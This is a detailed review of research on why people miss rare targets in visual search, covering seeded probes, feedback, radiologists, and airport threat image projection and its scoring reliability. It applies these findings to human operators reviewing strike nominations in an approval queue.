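In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in displays of 12 letters. Each student searched 250 displays without feedback, 10% of which contained a T, and another 250 of the same kind with 50 extra displays added. For 52 students, the extra displays came in a block halfway through, and half the displays in that block contained a T. For the other 50 students, the extra displays came at random points and all contained a T. After each extra search, the program circled the T if there was one and left the display up for three seconds.

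Both groups found more of the real Ts when there were extras. The researchers detected no difference in benefit between the block and the scattered probes, but the comparison was uneven. The scattered probes contained about twice as many Ts as the block, and half of the real displays came before the block could have helped. If the analysis averaged over all the real displays, as it appears to have done, it would understate how much the block helped afterwards.

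Students also took longer to decide that a display contained no T, about 3.0 seconds with the extras and 2.8 without. This would fit a higher quitting threshold, because people who search longer before giving up should find more targets of every kind.

The second experiment tested that idea. People now looked for either a T or an O among Ls, which resembled the T, and Qs, which resembled the O. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 real displays. The researchers scattered 50 probes with feedback among these displays and varied which letter the probes contained. Of the 160 people who provided data, some saw the same letter in every probe, while others saw the two letters in an 80/20 or 50/50 split.

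The table shows how much detection of a letter improved, according to how many of the probes contained it. The second column is calculated from the numbers of displays and counts real and inserted letters together. Without probes, the figure in that column was 10% for every letter.

| Share of probes containing the letter | Share of all displays containing it | Gain in detection, in standard deviations |
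|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The gain was largest for a letter that appeared in every probe, and there was no gain for a letter that never appeared in the probes. The 50% row seems slightly out of order, perhaps because the researchers pooled the two letters for that row. Pooling gave them twice as many displays per person and so less noise in each score.

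When all the probes contained Ts, the O made up 7.5% of what people saw, down from 10%. People detected it slightly less often. That drop could be chance, but the experiment gives no reason to think that probes for one target help people find another. People spent longer on displays without a target, about 2.8 seconds instead of 2.7, but they did not find the O more often.

This matching requirement seriously limits the usefulness of seeds. If an organisation seeded an approval queue only with out-of-date intelligence, its operators might get better at checking dates but no better at noticing schools. The organisation would still get an encouraging score, because the operators would catch most of the seeds.

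The problem may be smaller with real weapons than with letters, however. The researchers chose a T and an O because one has only straight lines and the other only curves, so a person gains nothing by looking for both in the same way. Real weapons have more in common, and people can to some extent search for a whole category. Becker and colleagues therefore suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might improve the detection of weapons in general, but they say this needs testing with more realistic images.

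### What people looked at

In the third experiment, 32 people searched larger displays of 24 letters while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. Participants detected 68.0% of real targets without probes and 75.6% with them.

Search errors, in which the person never looked at the target, fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays with a target, which accounted for about 70% of the total improvement. Identification errors, in which the person looked at the target but answered that there was none, did not change reliably, so there was no clear sign that people had become more willing to call something a target once they had looked at it.

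People didn't look at more of the display either. With probes, they looked at an average of 16.8 of the 24 letters before correctly answering that there was no target, and without probes they looked at 16.5, which is no reliable difference. But probes led them to favour letters that resembled the frequently probed target during roughly their first 12 fixations. Someone who had seen many probes with an O, for example, looked at the Qs first. People also found the frequently probed target after looking at fewer letters.

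The researchers conclude that probes work mainly by guiding attention towards things that look like the probed targets, which would explain why the benefit in the second experiment was so selective. The third experiment is less clear on selectivity, because detection improved for both targets and the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The longer searches seen in the other experiments did not recur in the third, so the researchers do not rule out that probes sometimes make people search for longer as well.

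Becker and colleagues also argue that probes improved people's ability to tell targets from other letters, because detection rose and false alarms did not. This argument is hard to test because false alarms were so rare. If people in the eye-tracking experiment raised false alarms on 0.5% of displays without a target, and probes changed only their criterion, then raising detection from 68.0% to 75.6% would increase the false alarm rate to about 0.9%. Over the 120 real displays without a target in each half of the experiment, this is roughly half a false alarm more per person, which an experiment with 32 people could easily miss. The eye movements are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed.

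The result might not carry over to searches where harmless things look like targets. A person rarely mistakes an L for a T after looking straight at it, but a screener may well mistake a hair dryer for a gun. Wolfe's volunteers had a harder task and did raise more false alarms after their block of frequent weapons.

### Whether the feedback matters

Probes make targets more common and also come with feedback. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave feedback on the probes to 43 people and none to 38 others, for whom a probe looked just like any other display. As before, one target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%.

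Across both groups, people detected 68.7% of real targets without probes and 74.4% with them. Most of the gain came from the frequently probed target, whose detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rate for the other target rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a reliable change. The overall gain did not differ detectably between people who got feedback and those who did not. The researchers conclude that probes work mainly because people come to expect the probed target more often.

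They still recommend feedback, for two reasons. First, people who got feedback detected more real targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. But these averages include the displays without probes, on which nobody got feedback. The feedback could have had a lasting effect on people who did the probe displays first, but the two groups might also have differed from the start.

The second reason is more convincing. Without feedback, people missed about 30% of the probes, and they could not learn that targets were common from probes they never noticed. This is the vicious circle from the vigilance research, in which a person who is already missing a lot will also miss many of the seeds, and so will learn less from them than someone who is searching well. Pointing out each missed seed breaks the circle.

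Weak evidence suggested that feedback matters most for targets that few probes contain. People seemed to get better at finding the target that appeared in 20% of the probes only when they received feedback. The researchers' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.042, but a two-sided test gives about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The sonar experiments give a further reason to think feedback helps, because the gain was larger than the added signals explained, though those experiments measured how fast people detected signals during a long watch.

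### How dense the probes were

Probes were common in these experiments. In the first, 250 real displays contained 25 Ts, and each of the 50 probes added another, so people saw a T in 75 of 300 displays, or 25%. In the second, the 150 real displays contained 30 targets, and adding 50 probes raised the share to 80 in 200, or 40%. The last two experiments used the same proportions.

The overall share of cases with a target depends on the prevalence among real cases (p) and the number of seeds for each real case (s):

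overall prevalence = (p + s) / (1 + s)

In the first experiment p was 0.1 and s was 0.2, which gives 25%. If real targets are so rare that p is practically zero, reaching 25% requires one seed for every three real cases. Few organisations would accept that rate, because a screener with 500 bags a day would have to look at about 167 extra images, and an operator with 30 nominations would get ten more that were fictional.

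None of these four experiments varied the total number of probes, so they do not show how the benefit shrinks as probes become rarer. The closest evidence comes from the target that appeared in only 20% of the probes, or ten of the 200 displays (one in 20). The gain for that target was barely significant in the second experiment, significant in the third and not significant in the fourth. One in 20 may therefore be close to the lowest rate that makes a noticeable difference in this kind of task, although competition from the other target, which appeared in more of the probes, could have held the gain down.

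Sparser seeds could arguably still work well where real targets are extremely rare. In the ideal-observer formula, with a d′ of 2, raising prevalence from 10% to 25% lowers the best criterion by about 0.55. One seed per 100 bags would raise the prevalence a screener sees from roughly one firearm in 300,000 items to about 1%, which lowers the best criterion by four. If people responded to prevalence as the formula predicts, this change would be much bigger than the one in the experiments.

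However, people respond much less than the formula predicts. In 2005, Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence. If seeds work only by making targets seem more common, one seed in 100 could at best bring a screener up to the level of those volunteers. Any further improvement would have to come from something else, such as feedback or knowing that a missed seed goes on one's record. The students in these experiments did not have jobs at stake, so the results give little evidence about the effect of recording missed seeds.

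It is also unclear how much of the low-prevalence effect the probes removed, because Becker and colleagues compared rare targets with and without probes but had no condition in which real targets were common. Their volunteers still missed about a quarter of the real targets in the third and fourth experiments, even though 40% of all displays contained a target.

### Remedies that add no targets

The "speeding tickets" from Wolfe's group, which were meant to make people search for longer, did not solve the problem. Other researchers showed each display in two halves, one after the other, which did not help either. Two further studies used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but people did not search more thoroughly, and the effect of target rarity was as large as before. These results count against designing an approval queue so that the "approve"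 button stays inactive for ten seconds. The delay might prevent some accidental presses, but operators could still wait it out without reading the file.

People who were videotaped while they searched found more targets overall, but the gap in detection between rare and common targets stayed the same. Researchers count this as a failure because they want to explain the gap, but it would be a success for an organisation that wants fewer misses.

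The same distinction may explain a disagreement about second readers. If two people search the same image and each independently misses 30% of targets, both will miss only 9%. Becker and colleagues cite the 2007 paper by Wolfe's group as evidence that a second reader does not reduce the effect of rarity. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites the same paper as evidence that it does. Kunar and other colleagues also found a reduction in their own 2021 experiment. A second reader could catch some of the targets the first one missed and still miss more targets when they are rare.

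Second readers are expensive, and the 9% figure holds only if the two readers' misses are unrelated. If both find the same knife hard to see, both will tend to miss it. In an approval queue, a second operator who sees that a colleague has approved a strike might also look less carefully, so a test of this remedy should hide the first decision from the second operator.

Taylor and colleagues (2022) eliminated the effect of rarity by telling people to pick the item in each display that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. When there was a target, people usually picked it, but they also picked something in every display without one. At 1% prevalence, that means 99 harmless items picked for every display that contains a target.

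Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) therefore added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was really a target. The effect of rarity returned at this step. Evidently, getting people to look at the most suspicious item is not enough if they then dismiss it. The same could happen if operators working through a queue had to name the weakest point of each nomination before deciding. An operator might correctly identify the age of the intelligence as the weakest point and still approve the strike.

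Navalpakkam and colleagues reduced the effect by paying people for correct answers and fining them for missed targets, and experiments on unequal rewards by Hadjipanayi and colleagues support this result. Kunar and colleagues tested motives other than money. In one experiment, people who signed a pledge to do their best before searching for letters missed fewer of the rare ones. A pledge made no difference when people searched mammograms for signs of cancer. Looking for cancer may have been motivating in itself, as the researchers had expected, leaving little for the pledge to add. Yet in another mammogram experiment, people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Each condition had only about 20 people, so these contrasts are suggestive at best.

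Some researchers have given people false feedback about their performance. In the first of the Kunar experiments, 60 people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16%, and a third got no feedback. The group told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the other two groups but raised more false alarms. Favorable feedback had no detectable effect. The unfavorable feedback did not reliably change people's ability to tell mammograms with a cancer from those without, so it seems to have lowered their criterion for reporting one.

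When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, people did not miss fewer cancers, and they still raised more false alarms. An earlier experiment by Schwark and colleagues used subtler false feedback. On 20% of the displays without a target, the program told people that they had missed one. They then missed fewer real targets and raised more false alarms. This feedback works rather like a seed, since it makes targets seem more common than they are, but there is no target for the person to find. An employer who used it would also risk being found out if anyone checked the picture again.

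Honest feedback on real cases can work when someone can establish the right answer. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* followed a group of factory inspectors who checked glass products over ten months. After 12 weeks the inspectors began to get faster feedback on their performance, and the percentage of faults they missed fell by half. They became better at detecting faults, so the drop was not due only to rejecting glass more readily. Because the study compared the same group before and after the change, other events in the factory at the time could have contributed.

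## Tests of working screeners and clinicians

When researchers tested airport screeners, readers of cervical smears and radiologists, they mostly found the same pattern as in volunteers, even though most of the volunteers had little training and lost nothing by missing a target. A working screener or radiologist has practised for months or years and knows that a miss could lead to deaths, which might have made her search thoroughly however rare the targets were. In the meta-analysis, too, professionals shifted their criterion about as much as other people.

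### Airport screeners

Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American screeners as part of their final evaluation after training, when they had good reason to try hard. The screeners looked for threats in simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags held a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags held a threat, and the screeners got feedback and found a larger share of the threats.

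Threats became rare again in the last block, but the screeners did better than in the first three and needed less evidence to report a threat. Wolfe's earlier volunteers had improved in the same way after a short block of frequent weapons. By then the new screeners had also practiced for four blocks, which could explain part of the gain. They had only just finished training, so the experiment doesn't show whether years on the job would protect them.

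Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested professional screeners on simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, though the breaks made the work less distressing. Prevalence did shift the screeners' criterion. Finding an effect of rarity without a vigilance decrement supports treating the two as separate problems, but an hour may be too short to rule out a decrement. Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had professional screeners work for four hours. After the first hour, the screeners found fewer targets, raised fewer false alarms and answered faster, which suggests that they became less willing to stop a bag rather than worse at recognising weapons.

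The 2020 experiment also supports the doubts about d′ as a measure for baggage screening. As the screeners' criterion moved, z(hit rate) changed by only about 0.6 for each unit of change in z(false alarm rate), whereas d′ assumes a slope of 1. Suppose a screener catches 80% of search targets and stops 10% of harmless bags, and then becomes stricter until she stops only 2% of harmless bags. With a slope of 0.6, she now catches 65% of the targets. Her d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.4, which suggests that she has become better at telling targets from harmless items, although she has only started to require more evidence before stopping a bag. Her dₐ, which allows for the slope, stays at about 2.0.

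By the same arithmetic, d′ can hold steady while sensitivity falls. If this screener's d′ had stayed at 2.1 when she became stricter, her hit rate would have dropped to 53% and her dₐ to 1.6. Caruso and colleagues used pooled d′ to reach their finding that rarity does not reliably reduce sensitivity. In baggage screening, a steady d′ with a stricter criterion could mean that people have become somewhat worse at recognising threats as well as more reluctant to report them.

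Checking identity documents is closer to an approval queue, because screeners usually let the person through. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes security professionals who failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. It also notes that screeners could not get feedback on every real case, because if someone already knew the right answer, no screener would be needed.

### Cancers hidden among ordinary mammograms

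Doctors who screen healthy people for cancer look for targets about as rare as those in these experiments, and much of the evidence on experts comes from these doctors. One experiment tested cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears, in Boston and South Wales. They judged photographs of cells, of which 50% were abnormal in one condition and 2% or 5% in the other. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal cells at the higher prevalence and 30% at the lower one. In South Wales the figures were 27% and 42%. The two groups saw different images, so the gap between them does not mean that the Boston cytologists were better.

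The cytologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists who believed they were reading real patients' mammograms. It is a rare example of researchers inserting test cases into the everyday work of highly trained professionals.

Robyn Birdwell, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, chose 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed a cancer. Some of these cancers had been found at screening and confirmed by biopsy. Others were visible in hindsight on mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before the cancer was found. The other 50 came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

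The researchers gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth, requisition number and patient identifier, along with a suitable medical history. They kept the true year of birth so that the patient's age still matched the images. Over nine months, they slipped the cases one by one into the hospital's normal screening work. They could do this because the radiologists read screening mammograms in batches, hours or days after the women had gone home.

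The inserted cases carried false details to protect the women in the images. To keep the cases out of the hospital's records, the study blocked official reports on them, so a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned then that the case was a test. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, so they presumably knew that some kind of test was under way. None of them reported recognising an inserted case as outside the normal workload.

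A radiologist who wrongly calls a seed normal sends nobody for treatment, so the researchers had to intervene only when someone reported cancer. In an approval queue, however, an operator's approval normally leads to an attack, so the system would have to stop every wrongly approved seed before it reached anyone who could act on it.

The inserted cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the radiologists' work from about 0.3% to about 1%. Those rounded figures imply some 7,000 real mammograms, or one inserted case for every 70 real ones. Each inserted case went to only one radiologist. Nine months after the last inserted case, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, this time knowing it was a study.

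| | Ordinary work, about 1% prevalence | Study session, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c, calculated from these rates | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their ordinary work. In the study session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so a trained reader could see every one of them. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the six radiologists who took part in both halves, and when they left out any case that the same person had read twice.

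The 30% is based on only 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 19% and 44%. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. On these figures, the radiologists were stricter in their ordinary work, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, but they also seem to have been slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. That second difference could easily be chance, because the false alarm rate in ordinary work comes from ten mammograms out of 50. If it is real, a stricter criterion does not fully explain the results.

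The setting is an obvious possible explanation, since the radiologists did their ordinary work in a clinic and the later session in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues would have preferred to change only the prevalence, but radiologists who normally see three cancers in 1,000 women would have noticed if 10% of their cases suddenly had cancer, let alone 50%. They also could not have tested 1% prevalence in the laboratory, because 50 cancers would have required 5,000 mammograms, or 150 hours of reading for each radiologist at the pace of the study session.

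Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because doctors should try harder for patients they believe are real than for a study. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) offers some support. Nine radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others, and on average they had done better in the clinic. Radiologists therefore don't seem to read better in a laboratory in general. But cancer was much rarer in the clinic, so the 2008 result also shows that rarity doesn't necessarily make overall performance worse. A radiologist who misses more cancers can still do better overall if she sends fewer healthy women for further tests.

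The study also provides slight evidence that sparse seeding may achieve little. The seeds tripled the prevalence of cancer, yet the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. The study had no period without seeds for comparison, so the seeds may have helped somewhat. However, the radiologists learned about a seed only when they tried to report it as abnormal, so they got no feedback on the cancers they missed. The method worked better as a way of measuring performance. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make it part of routine quality checks, because it shows how many known cancers radiologists miss under normal conditions.

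### Why some radiologists showed no effect

Ten years earlier, Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. They varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images from 2% to 28% and measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

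The area under the curve does not depend on the criterion, which is how suspicious an image must look before the radiologist acts on it. Suppose a radiologist rates her suspicion from 0 to 100 and orders further tests for any image above 50. If rarity leads her to rate every image 15 points lower, the area under the curve does not change, because the images stay in the same order. But an abnormal image that would have scored 60 now scores 45, and she orders no further tests. Gur's result is therefore compatible with a large rise in missed abnormalities. Evans and colleagues report that a later analysis of the same data found that the ratings did change with prevalence, in a way consistent with a shift in criterion.

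The range of prevalences may also matter, since even the lowest level in Gur's experiment was about seven times the prevalence of cancer in breast screening. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* concludes from the sparse literature that rarity is a problem for radiologists only below 1%. The cytologists' results make a sharp boundary at 1% unlikely for experts in general, because their misses rose at prevalences of 2% or 5%. The kind of image could also explain some of the disagreement, since the evidence for an effect on accuracy is weaker for chest X-rays than for mammograms.

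Feedback may be another reason. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which experts and novices tried to tell blast cells, a sign of blood cancer, from healthy white blood cells. When blast cells were rare and people got feedback, both groups demanded more evidence before reporting one. Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted reliably. But professionals can show the effect without feedback, as the new airport screeners did when threats were rare. The radiologists in the mammography study had learned from 5 to 30 years of practice that cancer was rare, so they didn't need an experimenter to tell them.

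### Items that almost never appear

Even 0.3% is far above the prevalence of guns at airports, but ordinary experiments cannot test much lower rates. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a volunteer would have to search 20,000 bags to see 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this limit by using data from Airport Scanner, the mobile game in which players found only about a quarter of the rarest illegal items. The data covered more than 20 million bag searches, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013).

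With so many searches, the researchers could plot how often players found each kind of item against how often it appeared. The hit rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the item's frequency, a relationship that accounted for 92% of the variation between items. On this curve, a drop in frequency from 1% to 0.1% lowers the hit rate by about as many percentage points as a drop from 10% to 1%. Even a difference as small as that between one item in 1,000 and one in 10,000 can therefore affect the hit rate considerably.

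In medical screening, too, some targets within a single task are much rarer than others. Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of mammograms show a cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, a sign of possible cancer. If radiologists behaved like the players, they would miss this sign more often than other signs that were just as visible.

The players' results are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how many weapons real screeners miss. Players search simplified bags on a phone for fun, and lose only points if they miss a gun. Many have never been trained to recognize rare items, whereas professionals may have studied pictures of items they have never seen at work. Training might therefore flatten the curve considerably, but it is less likely to eliminate it, because rarity also affected trained screeners and cytologists in controlled experiments.

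### What radiologists think of seeds

A seeding programme will also last only if professionals tolerate the seeds. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* describes a survey of members of an American association of university radiologists about using fictional patients to monitor their performance in real time. Of the 153 who replied, 44% opposed the idea, 31% supported it and 25% were neutral. Only 10% of the members answered, so those with strong feelings may be over-represented.

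Their most common objection, chosen by 89%, was that it would take time from clinical work. Many (84%) expected confusion when a radiologist tried to phone in an urgent finding about a patient who did not exist. Majorities also feared liability in court (72%) and disciplinary action (67%), and 63% worried about the distraction of constantly wondering which cases were real. That last worry is more serious in a strike queue, where an operator who suspects that a doubtful nomination is "only a test" might give it less thought.

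The radiologists were more open to seeds as a way of learning. Nearly all (97%) thought the radiologist should receive the results, and 57% would also send them to a supervisor in radiology. 55% wanted the feedback immediately. Most (87%) would include cases of typical difficulty, but only 27% would include rare diseases, which are the hardest to catch because they are rare.

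## Threat image projection at airports: how it works and what its records show

In June 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to equip airport checkpoints with threat image projection (TIP). Officials hoped that fictional guns would make screeners more diligent and leave a record of their answers, as Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to early proposals for artificial signals, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964. Airports' records since then provide good evidence of how well screeners find fictional threats, weaker evidence of how well they find real weapons, and very little evidence of whether the fictional threats make screeners better.

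### From the library to the record

A screener starts a session at the X-ray machine by logging in with her own user ID. The TIP software has a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of threats, with no bag around them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the libraries at one European airport, where home-made bombs made up 60% or more of the images and guns and knives made up most of the rest. Each object appeared from four angles, so a library of 1,000 images contained about 250 objects.

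The software picks a passenger's bag and an image at random, such as a pistol seen from the side, and merges the pistol into the X-ray image of the bag. The real bag is still in the machine, but the pistol exists only on the screen. The screener gets no warning that a seed is coming. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which contains the EU's detailed aviation security rules, prohibited any such warning in the version in force in January 2020.

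If she notices the pistol, she presses the button for a suspected threat, and a message immediately tells her that it was a test. If she clears the bag or runs out of time, the message tells her that she missed a test item. In both cases, the EU rules required the message to appear with the image, without covering it, and to stay until she dismissed it, which lets her look at the pistol if she missed it.

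After a hit, the pistol disappears and she has to inspect the bag again, because it might also contain a real threat. If she presses the button when there is no seed, the message shows this, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The software stores each hit or miss under her user ID, and the EU rules required it to keep the results for at least 12 months.

TIP systems typically project threats into 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser and colleagues, and the airport they studied aimed for 2.9%. At that rate, a screener who checks 500 bags a day would see 14 or 15 projected threats. Each one adds no bag to the queue and requires only a second look at a real bag, so it creates less extra work than the added displays in the laboratory. But projected threats are also less frequent than the lowest rate that seemed to make a noticeable difference in the probe experiments,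 which was about one display in 20.

### Prepared images of whole bags

Some systems use a different kind of seed, an X-ray image of a whole bag with a threat already inside it. Staff can check these images in advance and discard any that look wrong or are too easy. But checkpoint screeners can see the luggage and would notice if a rucksack went into the machine and a suitcase appeared on the screen. Airports therefore use whole-bag images for hold baggage, the checked luggage that screeners often inspect out of sight of the passengers.

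With prepared images, airports can also show screeners bags known to be harmless. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a library based on 64 home-made bombs. Each bomb appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty, and each bag also appeared without the bomb. If a screener stops the harmless version, the software can count a false alarm, so the airport can calculate her sensitivity and criterion as well as her hit rate.

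The record for cabin baggage is less informative. The software records when a screener presses the button and there is no seed, but many of these alarms are correct because the bag contains a real prohibited item, such as a knife or a bottle of water that breaks the rules on liquids. The system that Buser and colleagues studied kept only total counts of these alarms, so they could not calculate false alarm rates. Airports generally judge cabin screeners by their hit rate alone.

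A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect hit rate, and screeners differ a great deal in how readily they press it. Among the 333 cabin screeners in the 2005 study, the share of bags on which they raised an alarm when there was no seed ranged from 0% to 19%.

Suppose one screener finds 80% of seeds and stops 2% of harmless bags, while an equally skilled colleague stops 15% of harmless bags. With the slope of 0.6 from the experiment on 20-minute sessions, the colleague would find about 93% of seeds. Her hit rate is higher only because of her criterion. She would probably catch more real weapons too, so an airport might prefer her if it has enough staff to search the harmless bags she stops.

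### Libraries, minimum scores and missing data

In EU countries, TIP is one of several measures that a national security plan can include. Another is searching a fixed share of bags by hand. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass an image test before they resume screening, as Riz à Porta and colleagues explained in 2022. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The 2020 version of the EU rules required national authorities to check that the projected threats were realistic and the libraries up to date. For prepared bags, the library had to be large enough that a screener would not normally see the same bag twice within 12 months.

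Britain requires TIP for cabin baggage. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company, a government contractor, reviews the images in new libraries for the regulator and the transport ministry, and each month analyses the results from British airports. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Threat image projection* announced that from 2024 every library used with explosive detection systems for cabin baggage would need approval. To renew the approval, the operator has to change 10% of the images. A running log of the ministry's list of approved libraries, govdiff's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2024), shows that the ministry extended the list to hold baggage in April 2026 and added new approvals that July.

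*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes the American rules. The TSA's security director at each airport had to review TIP results every month and send any screener who scored below a secret target for retraining. The TSA did not always have the results, and in the 2013 fiscal year nearly 14% of airports sent none to its national database. Staff had to download the data by hand from older machines. On some newer ones, the software was incompatible and the TSA had switched TIP off for an extended period.

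GAO warned that the TSA could not be sure screeners were getting the retraining they needed. The TSA issued a new directive and handbook in October 2016 and began following up with airports about missing data. A seeding programme can therefore officially be in place for years while some of the people it covers see no seeds, and an organisation would discover this only by checking for missing results.

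### How many seeds a fair score needs

An airport that retrains screeners for low scores needs to know how much of a low score is bad luck. One screener may get easy guns in half-empty bags while another gets bombs under laptops. The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between screeners that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. It ranges from zero, when all the variation is chance, to one, when none of it is.

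Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. For cabin baggage, the correlation across screeners was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven months. For hold baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. The hold-baggage test items were harder, so screeners' scores differed more, and each bomb stayed in the same place in the same bag, which removed one source of chance variation.

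Buser and colleagues examined cabin baggage again with far more data, 1,199,838 seeds that 728 screeners answered over four years. At an insertion rate of 2.9%, that implies about 41 million bag images. For each half-year, they paired each screener's consecutive seeds and randomly split each pair between two groups. They then correlated the two groups' hit rates across screeners and averaged the correlations over 10,000 random splits.

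Such a correlation gives the reliability of only half the seeds, and more seeds make a more reliable score. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a score has reliability r₁ and the number of seeds increases by a factor of k, the new reliability is:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

For example, doubling the number of seeds behind a score with a reliability of 0.7 gives a predicted reliability of 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The formula comes from research on standardised tests, in which everyone answers the same questions, so it might not have worked for seeds that differ from person to person. Buser and colleagues compared its predictions with the reliabilities they measured for different numbers of seeds and found a close match.

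| Reliability | Seeds needed, first half-year | Seeds needed, last half-year | Average over eight half-years | Bags at 2.9% for that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 | 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 | 7,400 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 | 16,600 |

By the usual standards for psychological tests, a reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups or to get a first impression of a person. If a score is used to decide who needs retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9. The screeners at this airport answered an average of 345 seeds per half-year, enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9.

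Suppose a screener would find 88% of seeds in the long run and the minimum score is 85%. By chance alone, she would fall below the minimum about one time in six if the airport judged her on 125 seeds, and about one time in 50 if it used 481. A monthly review, like the American one, would use only about 58 seeds at the European airport's average. She would then fall below the minimum about one month in four, and the reliability of the score would be only about 0.5.

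A score for one kind of threat needs just as many seeds of that kind. Knives made up roughly 15% of one of the airport's two libraries. If the software drew evenly from it, 345 seeds would include only about 50 knives, too few to identify the screeners who are poor at finding them.

The number of seeds needed roughly doubled over the four years because screeners' hit rates rose. The average hit rate was below 90% in the first five half-years. As more screeners came close to a perfect score, the real differences between them shrank faster than the random variation in their scores, so reliability fell. By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had answered too few seeds for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody had answered the 728 required for 0.9.

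The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the objects in the library, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. A screener who received the average number of seeds in all four years would have seen each object about five or six times, usually from different angles and always with feedback. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, which would reduce the repetition somewhat.

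They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This would restore the differences between screeners' scores, but it would also make scores from different years hard to compare, because a fall might only mean that the images had become harder. An airport could keep a small fixed set of images for long-term comparisons, though screeners might learn to recognise them.

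### Comparing the scores with covert tests

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing. In a covert test, someone follows instructions to carry a real prohibited object through the checkpoint, and the screeners do not know it is a test. Buser and colleagues compared the results of such tests at the same airport with the screeners' TIP scores. They included only tests where the object was in a bag, and most of the objects were bombs.

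Screeners found the object in 79% of these tests. The odds of finding it rose by a factor of about 1.46 for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP hit rate. If a typical screener finds 79% of the objects, one whose TIP hit rate is a standard deviation above average would find about 85%, and one whose rate is a standard deviation below would find about 72%. The difficulty of the test mattered much more. The odds of finding the object in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so a screener who found 90% of the easiest objects would find about half of the hardest.

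The paper's figures are inconsistent. The number of covert tests is 1,184 in some places and 1,194 in another, and the number of screeners is 474 or 468. The tests listed by type of object add up to 1,483, about 300 more than either total. The odds ratio is 1.481 in the text but 1.463 in the table of results, and the table's value follows from the model's coefficient. The difference between the odds ratios is trivial, but the extra tests are harder to explain.

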